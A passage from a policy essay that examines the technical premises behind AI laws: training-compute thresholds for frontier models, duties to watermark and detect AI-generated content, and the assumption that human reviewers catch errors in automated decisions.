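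Under SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), credit the working group with "sound principles" and cover transparency, public trust and whistleblowers, but they contain no reason for choosing 10^26.

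As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an amendment, signed in March 2026, that removed the cost minimum and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition and its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

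Later that July, six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace much of this state legislation. The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced California's revenue threshold with one based mainly on spending. A "large" developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

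The wording shows how the definition was copied. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" reappears in the California, Illinois and federal texts. The federal drafters also took over California's list of what to count, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has "substantial modification" in place of "material modification". The bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Taken literally, the bill would have companies add up the training compute of changes that may involve no training. The definition is also circular, because only a frontier model can undergo a substantial modification, and the count is supposed to decide whether a model is a frontier model. It looks as if someone adjusted a borrowed sentence without working through it. Commerce Department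 officials could correct the error in regulations.

Legislators did have a decent non-technical reason to copy, because a company that operates in every state would rather apply one definition than four. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and welcomed the three state laws as the start of "a de facto national framework".

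### The European and Korean versions

The EU's negotiators were settling their chapter on general-purpose models when Biden signed his order, and CSIS describes the order's threshold as a benchmark for them. They set their own threshold at a tenth of that level, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it covered models already on the market.

Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can therefore try to show that a model above the threshold is less capable than the most advanced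 models, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

The European legislators also explained their reason in recital 111. They made the modest claim, which was true in 2024, that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art at the time, and they described the threshold as an initial one.

South Korea uses the American figure of 10^26. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT explained that it had considered foreign trends "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The federal order had been revoked ten months earlier. The only American statute with that number was California's, then six weeks old, which the ministry cites in an attachment beside the EU's 10^25. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the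 final rules, in force since January 2026, also require that the system be state of the art and that it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add models below the line | adopted 2024 |
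| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | Foundation model; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | signed September 2025 |
| South Korean decree | 10^26 or more | State of the art, and potential for widespread, significant impact | in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | As in California | amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | As in California | signed July 2026 |
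| FRONTIER Act (bill) | more than 10^26 | Foundation model; heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | introduced July 2026 |

Even people who write professionally about these thresholds get the unit wrong. The English text of the Korean ministry's release, Eichen's article and the CSIS report all describe FLOP as operations per second, which is a speed, but the legal thresholds are totals. The 2023 order used both measures, because it also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would need about eleven and a half days to carry out 10^26 operations. No computer can do that many in one second, so a statute that mistakenly set its threshold at 10^26 operations per second would not cover anyone.

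Proposals for international treaties show how loosely the evidence constrains the choice of threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specific compute limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. All four limits are powers of ten, which suggests that the drafters picked an order of magnitude rather than calculated the point at which danger begins.

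### How well compute tracks capability

Epoch AI has tested something close to the premise in reverse, by estimating language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. Its researchers took models whose compute they knew and fitted a curve between compute and score on each of several benchmarks. They then left out one model at a time and estimated its compute from its scores. On average they were off by a factor of 2.2. Their estimate for Llama was close, at 2.6 × 10^25 operations against an actual 3.8 × 10^25, but DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with more than four times its actual compute.

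For models of one generation, the premise holds up fairly well. An error by a factor of two or even five hardly matters when a regulator wants to tell 10^23 from 10^26, but it matters much more near the threshold. Epoch's researchers listed 22 models that they thought were under 10^25 but could not confidently place there. They also restricted the test to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better, because older models got less out of each operation. They did not try the method on models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of these limits point to ways in which capability depends on more than training compute.

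As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, accepts that this progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

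If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would require 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in 2026. One that required 10^26 in 2023 would require 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range, from a halving every five months to one every fourteen, puts the 2026 figure for the first capability between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24, which is well below 10^25 even at the slowest rate.

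Falling costs undermine a dollar figure in the same way. A law review essay, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), cites a projection that the price of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Under SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, a model had to exceed both the compute figure and $100 million, so cheaper chips would gradually have taken models out of the law's reach. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act ended that effect. The essay has weaker evidence that this had already happened. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at just under 10^26 operations, which is the top of Epoch AI's estimated range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.4 × 10^25.

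Distillation transfers capability from a large model to one whose own training takes little compute. Suppose a developer has the 405-billion-parameter Llama write 2 trillion tokens of text and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 10^23 operations. Writing the text takes about 1.6 × 10^24, because the large model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the count, so the EU total would be about seventeen times the compute of the training run alone, but still less than a fifth of the threshold. The original RAISE Act covered distillation by name, at least from frontier models, but CSIS points out that the clause would not reach other ways developers might find to build small, powerful models.

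The Center for Data Innovation also lists quantization, pruning and sparse upcycling as ways developers obtain smaller models from large ones. These are poor examples. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits and pruning removes some of them, but on the natural reading of SB 53 the operations used to train the original model still count towards the smaller model's total. Sparse upcycling makes a model bigger by turning it into one with several specialised parts.

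In reinforcement learning after pre-training, a developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour what worked. The American definitions include this compute in a single total, where every operation counts the same. But an operation of reinforcement learning can add far more to a model's skill at mathematics or programming than another operation of pre-training.

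The best-known case is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by further training an earlier model, V3, mainly with reinforcement learning, though CSIS calls it a distilled model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are used to process any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. By DeepSeek's account, the additional training for R1 cost about $294,000, against about $5.6 million for V3's final run. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 operations to train. A regulator relying only on the EU's threshold would have put two models of similar ability on opposite sides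 of it.

Both are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Some of their ability comes from inference compute, the compute spent when a model is used. A model of Llama's size uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning may give the user a much better answer from the same weights, but it doesn't change the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) states that every existing threshold regime depends on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It also reports work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities below a training threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model.

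Inference compute only partly weakens the premise. Developers can give a large model time to reason too, so a bigger training run still tends to produce the better model when both models get the same inference budget. But a law can no longer treat training compute as an upper limit on what a model will achieve in use.

### How many models are over the line

The largest training runs have grown faster than methods have improved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute of frontier systems. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier when a legislature adopts it is a tenth of the frontier level within two years.

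By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, not counting 22 uncertain ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. It starts from expected spending on the largest run and assumes that developers will spread compute across other models as they have in the past. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528, but even the low scenario is far more than a handful.

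The actual count has been lower than Epoch AI expected. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch's database had three models over 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers may have made fewer large models than expected, but more likely outsiders can no longer tell which models are that large. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold. It put Claude Opus 4, which is not among the later three, at 1.5 × 10^26, but warned that the figure was speculative. It gave no estimate for several of the strongest models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

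A company covered by California's SB 53 knows how many chips it used and for how long, whether or not it tells Epoch AI. CSIS's conclusion from the three models, that the law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, therefore doesn't follow. The public can't check these figures, however, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the thresholds it examined all rely on what developers report themselves.

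### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds point to their timing and low burden, and do not claim that compute measures risk. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because someone has to reserve the chips, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Two people can also agree on the count. A threshold exempts nearly all developers, an advantage that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts near the top of its case. The Thomson developers could have shown with a short calculation that they fell below it. Compute then serves as a first filter, and regulators use better methods to examine the models above the threshold.

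The EU's version fits this defence well, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can consider models below the threshold. The American version fits it only in part, because the three state laws and the federal bill use the figure itself to define a frontier model. A model below 10^26 is not a frontier model even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous, and no state official can classify it as one without new legislation. South Korea's extra conditions can only exclude models, so they don't bring dangerous models below the threshold under the law either.

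Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, wrote the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that legislators who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at what scale. The release of DeepSeek's R1 within a year of her paper supports her point about change. It doesn't show that compute was useless as a signal, and Epoch AI's test with hidden models suggests that compute was a useful signal for models of the same period and type.

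The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally argues for light regulation, makes the opposite complaint, that the threshold will cover harmless models. It cites Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models over the threshold by 2030 and warns of a "compliance tax". The argument is weaker against the American laws, because Epoch counts models, while the costly duties fall only on companies with large revenues or budgets. A company with twenty models over the threshold publishes one safety framework. The complaint has more force in Europe, where there is no revenue floor and a developer such as France's Mistral has to rebut the presumption for a model no longer considered advanced.

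Critics at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would rather regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models than the models themselves, since any list of model characteristics may quickly go out of date. American laws have partly adopted this approach by adding a test of company spending to the compute threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the spending test applies only to companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This condition will seldom exclude a company that spends billions on AI. It would exclude a small laboratory whose efficient method kept it below the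 threshold, though Carnegie's approach would miss that laboratory too.

LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's working group that a threshold could turn out too broad, too narrow or both at once. A fixed threshold can become too broad as training runs get bigger and more models exceed it, and too narrow as methods improve and the best model below it becomes more capable. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

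Which fault matters more depends on what a law is for. The EU's legislators defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so their threshold ought to rise as those models advance, and one proposal would already raise it to 10^26 operations. The American legislators defined catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a foreseeable contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The knowledge a model needs to help someone make a biological weapon does not increase as other models improve. If a model needed 10^26 operations to acquire that knowledge in 2023, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a model needs fewer than 4 × 10^24 now. By that definition, an American threshold that was right in 2023 ought to have come down, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it.

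## Duties to mark and detect AI-generated content

EU and California legislators want people to be able to find out whether AI made a picture, recording or text, so they require the companies that build AI systems to mark what those systems produce. The technical premise is that companies can mark AI output in a way that survives ordinary use, such as copying, compression and light editing, and that a detector can then tell the output from human work.

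### The duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Recital 133 lists possible techniques, including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints.

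The feasibility qualifier appears only in the sentence about quality. Read literally, the article requires providers to mark every output, even if no one knows how, and feasibility limits only how good the mark must be. Nobody could comply for a one-word answer, which has no room for a mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, avoid that result by treating very short outputs as outside the duty. They also allow an exemption for content consumed live, as in a video game, if marking isn't feasible and the players know that AI made it.

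California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text, the medium in which the premise is weakest. It applied to companies whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These companies had to hide a "latent" disclosure in the content, give users the option of a visible label and provide a free detection tool. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the visible label had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

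The legislature has since amended the law twice. AB 853, of October 2025, moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028 (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative*). SB 1000 followed on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the law became operative. It dropped the million-user threshold and the visible-label option, and it includes a finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing" (CalMatters, 2026).

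Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, explained the changes in a statement reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). He wrote that the 2024 law no longer described the leading techniques accurately, and that some methods could not yet withstand compression, added noise or file conversion. By his account, one premise had become outdated within two years and another had been too optimistic from the start. SB 1000 moved the feasibility qualifier to the start of the hidden-disclosure duty, so it now covers the whole duty. It also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is a better name because the tool only reads the company's own marks and cannot recognise AI output in general.

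### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Signed metadata is a note inside a file. The program that makes the file computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the content, writes a statement such as "made with this AI system at this time", and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the content or the note has been changed. False alarms, in which human-made content is identified as AI-generated, are therefore almost impossible. The usual standard is C2PA, which camera makers also use. OpenAI has added such notes to its generated images since 2024.

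The note can be lost because it is separate from the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists re-saving, format conversion and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its note, and people do all of these without meaning to deceive. Text pasted into an email has no file to carry a note.

An image watermark changes the picture itself. In a simple version, a secret key generates a pattern that assigns a plus or a minus to each pixel. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, the program raises every plus pixel by one level and lowers every minus pixel by one, a change too small to see. To check a picture, a detector adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. In an unmarked picture the two sums nearly cancel. If the picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels, chance leaves a difference of around 50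 × √1,000,000, or 50,000. In a marked picture every pixel adds one to the difference, for a total of a million, or twenty times the chance level. Even if compression destroyed three quarters of that signal, the rest would still be five times the chance level. Commercial systems train neural networks to place and read the mark, but they too add up many signals that are individually invisible.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

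A paragraph has a few hundred words, while a picture has a million pixels, and a reader can see every word. A text watermark therefore has to be hidden in choices between words that would work equally well.

A language model writes one token (treated here as a word) at a time, choosing from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. In the best-known watermarking scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a program acts before the model chooses each word. It feeds a secret key and the preceding word into a function that splits the vocabulary into two lists, then makes the words on one list slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who has the key can recreate the lists and count how many favoured words the text contains.

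A writer who doesn't know the key will still hit the favoured lists by chance. If the lists hold a share p of the vocabulary, a text of T words should contain about pT favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(Tp(1 − p)). If the detector counts g favoured words, it computes

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

With p = 0.5, a 200-word text with 130 favoured words has a z-score of (130 − 100) / √50, or 4.2. Fewer than two human-written passages in 100,000 would score that high. With 110 favoured words the score is 1.4, which about one human passage in twelve would reach, so it is too weak to show that the text is watermarked. A 40-word text with 26 favoured words has the same 65 percent share as the first example, but its z-score is only 1.9, which about one human passage in thirty would reach. For a given share, z grows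 with the square root of the length. *Watermarking AI Text with Markov Chains*, a post about a related scheme, gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

A text watermark also requires that the model have some choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than an essay of the same length.

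Anthropic's own method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it favours no list of words. It belongs to a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words determine a secret number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. If the model gives a candidate probability q, the program picks the candidate with the highest value of r^(1/q). For example, if the model gives "overcast" 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and their secret numbers are 0.5 and 0.7, the values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the program writes "grey". Over many sentences, it picks words exactly in proportion to the model's probabilities. But the picked words tend to have high secret numbers, which a detector with the key can confirm. Google's version uses knockout rounds between candidate words to similar effect.

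### What tests have found

Companies have published few measurements of the text watermarks they use. The most useful come from OpenAI, which set its detector to a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words), but 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed.

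A modest edit can greatly weaken a favoured-list watermark. Suppose someone changes a quarter of the words in the 200-word text at random. Each word's list depends on the word before it, so a word still carries the mark reliably only if both survive, and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent. The surplus of 30 favoured words shrinks to about 17, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.4, barely above the 2.3 threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Schemes whose lists depend on several preceding words lose more. A longer text partly compensates. According to Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in later work that marks could survive paraphrasing by people and by machines, but that the detector sometimes needed considerably more text.

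Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* warns that one false alarm in a hundred is unlikely to be good enough for education. Suppose that a university checks 10,000 short answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. At OpenAI's rates, the detector flags 800 of those and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote themselves, so about one accusation in ten is false. If the cheating students changed a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 170 of their answers and the same 90 others, so more than a third of the accusations are false. The university could require a higher z to reduce false accusations, but it would then catch fewer cheats.

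In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a study that assessed text-marking techniques for effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. The study found them promising, with reservations. When The Next Web (2026) examined Anthropic's system in August, the company had not released its rates of false alarms or misses.

### Watermarks and guesses about style

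Companies such as Pangram sell detectors that work without a key by looking for features common in AI prose, such as certain words and sentence patterns. The public tends to call both these and detectors that need a key "AI detectors", but their errors have different causes.

A watermark's key is unrelated to anyone's writing style, so a student who writes formulaically is no more likely than a novelist to match its thousands of secret random choices by chance. The operator can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate in advance, as long as the calculation doesn't count the same coincidence several times when phrases repeat. A style detector's false-alarm rate, however, depends on the writer. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark.

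A watermark detector finds only its own company's mark, so a negative result could mean that a person wrote the text, that another company's model wrote it, or that someone edited the mark away. Style detectors can also flag text that nobody marked.

### The European code and guidelines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is voluntary. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have signed it, and OpenAI supports it. Regulators will check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show in their own way how they comply with Article 50.

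The academics who drafted the code accepted that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text inside documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must add one to plain text longer than 200 tokens, though the drafters concede that it may be less reliable there. The drafters also rejected forensic detection, which doesn't rely on marks, as not mature enough to meet the Act's standard.

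Because a weak text watermark can mislead, the code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, until the technology improves. This precaution is sensible, but it gives up much of what the legislators wanted. The Commission says Article 50(2) is meant to enable people to distinguish AI-generated content, yet a person who receives a suspicious message will have no way to check it.

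The code sets no numerical threshold either. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" and test their marks against paraphrasing and repeated translation, but they may use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A detection rate of 17 percent after editing might therefore comply if nobody can show that a better rate was achievable. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the drafting group describe their rules as aligned with California's. That is fair for pictures and sound, but California has no counterpart to the European duty on text.

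Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, a solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, so no one has to use a tool that is not yet developed or on the market. The test is objective, so a small company can't use its own lack of skill as an excuse, although it can cite the cost of a solution. Providers must also upgrade their marks as the state of the art improves, so the duty becomes stricter without an amendment, which a fixed compute threshold would need to keep up with the technology. However, a company can't be sure in advance how robust its mark has to be, and fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

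The guidelines exempt source code, translations and grammar corrections. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide (Android Authority, *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, 2026). The company said it was complying with the AI Act and had no "durable way to scope it by region". Many users were angry, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

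Some people feared that watermarking would make prose worse. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) describes the watermark as a bias that makes certain words slightly more likely, which fits the favoured-list scheme better than it fits Claude's. Anthropic cites a test in which Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings, which is good evidence about average quality. Masnick isn't much worried about word choice, and his main objections are about scope and accusation.

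He has a good case for doubting that Anthropic needed to mark text worldwide. In October, OpenAI limited its watermark in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex to the EU, and let customers who build on its models opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The law did not clearly require more. A provider outside the EU can fall under the Act if people use its output there, but the Commission's guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use alone should not trigger the duty when the system isn't on the EU market.

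Claude's watermark also appears on translations, because the model chooses every word of them. If a journalist writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the English text will be marked, although the guidelines exempt translation. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Masnick fears that people hostile to any use of AI will treat the mark as proof of cheating. They can't easily do so yet, because Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations and some business customers. But educational organisations are eligible, and false or careless accusations do particular harm in education.

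Masnick claims more broadly that deepfakes, the original reason for the European duty, "aren't really much of a problem." The evidence the California committee assembled for SB 1000 contradicts him. It includes a fraud in Hong Kong in which fake colleagues on a video call persuaded an employee to transfer $25.6 million, and fake nude images of 16 pupils at a California middle school. But these cases involved pictures and sound, so they do little to justify marking text. A hidden mark would not have prevented either harm, because people don't run detectors during video calls and a fake nude humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

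### What a marking duty can achieve

If the premise is that a detector can tell AI output from human work, that premise is false, and specialists could have said so in 2024. A detector finds marks, and however good watermarks become, some people will always use systems that don't add them. The AI Act applies to providers of open-source systems too, but an authority can't fine an anonymous developer it can't find.

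The narrower claim that people can recognise a cooperative provider's AI-generated pictures, audio and video after ordinary handling is largely true, because two layers of marking back each other up. The law can achieve a good deal here if platforms read the marks, since most people who post AI images aren't trying to defeat a detector. A platform could label millions of files automatically, without users having to check anything. The European guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks, though the largest platforms have separate duties to deal with deceptive content. California's rules for platforms, which start in January, are meant to show users the labels.

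For text, the premise that AI-generated content can be marked and detected is only partly true, even when providers cooperate. It holds for long passages that leave the model some choice of wording and that nobody has edited much. Detection is therefore too unreliable to justify punishing a student, but it may be good enough to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-generated. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 unedited product reviews with a detector that catches 80 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If it flags 24.7 percent of the reviews, the model wrote about (24.7 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 30 percent, of them. The researcher can be fairly confident of that figure without knowing who wrote any particular review.

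A duty to mark fakes does little to stop people who set out to deceive. A legislature can do more by helping honest people prove that their material is genuine. California's rules for camera makers take this approach. A photographer whose camera signs each picture can show where it came from without a forger's cooperation. But this works only once most cameras sign their pictures, because until then an unsigned photograph may be a fake or may come from an older phone.

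## The assumption that a human overseer will catch errors

Legislators assume that a person overseeing an automated decision will notice and correct its mistakes. This is a technical premise, because researchers can test how well the person and the system perform together. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

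### Three laws that depend on a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affects them. A company can avoid this rule by involving a person in the process, but a token check doesn't count. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators expect the reviewer to know enough to judge the case on all its facts and to have the power to reverse the result.

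Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, lending or school admissions, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, "correctly interpret" its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained overseers and give them enough authority.

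The article requires only that someone be able to override each decision, not that anyone be present for it, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out. That may be an improvement on the GDPR. A clerk who signs every automated refusal is part of the decision but may contribute nothing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a supervisor who monitors the whole process and steps in when needed could protect people better. Neither law specifies in much detail what good oversight consists of, a gap Levitina (2024) criticises in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*.

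The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's first AI Act, was signed on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. If an automated system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job, a loan or a home, that person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and enough information about the system. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

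Under the statute, a review is not meaningful if the reviewer simply defers to the machine, so the definition can't be false. The premise is that employers and lenders can find people who will review the machine's decisions without simply deferring to it. They have to try only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nobody will ask for a review of a mistaken approval.

### How an overseer fails

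The first full statement of the problem came in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results.

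The best-documented way that overseers fail is automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides it into overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it and acting on the system's advice when it is wrong. People rely on the system in these ways partly to save effort and partly because they assume its judgment is better than theirs.

Overseers may also have too little time. According to the Ford School (2025), Green told the Financial Times that overseers work to a tight schedule with many cases to review. An extreme case is the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

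Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no criminal charges against Uber, which was testing the car. The driver bore some of the blame, since police found that she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom needs help. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, describe such operators as taking the blame for systems they could not meaningfully control. They see the same risk in Article 14, because any failure looks like the fault of an overseer who is supposed to understand the system.

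Overseers can also do damage by overruling a system that was right. Suppose software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who reverses 40 percent of the wrong decisions and only 5 percent of the right ones corrects 40 mistakes and makes 45 new ones. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses and f the share of right ones, then review reduces the number of errors only if

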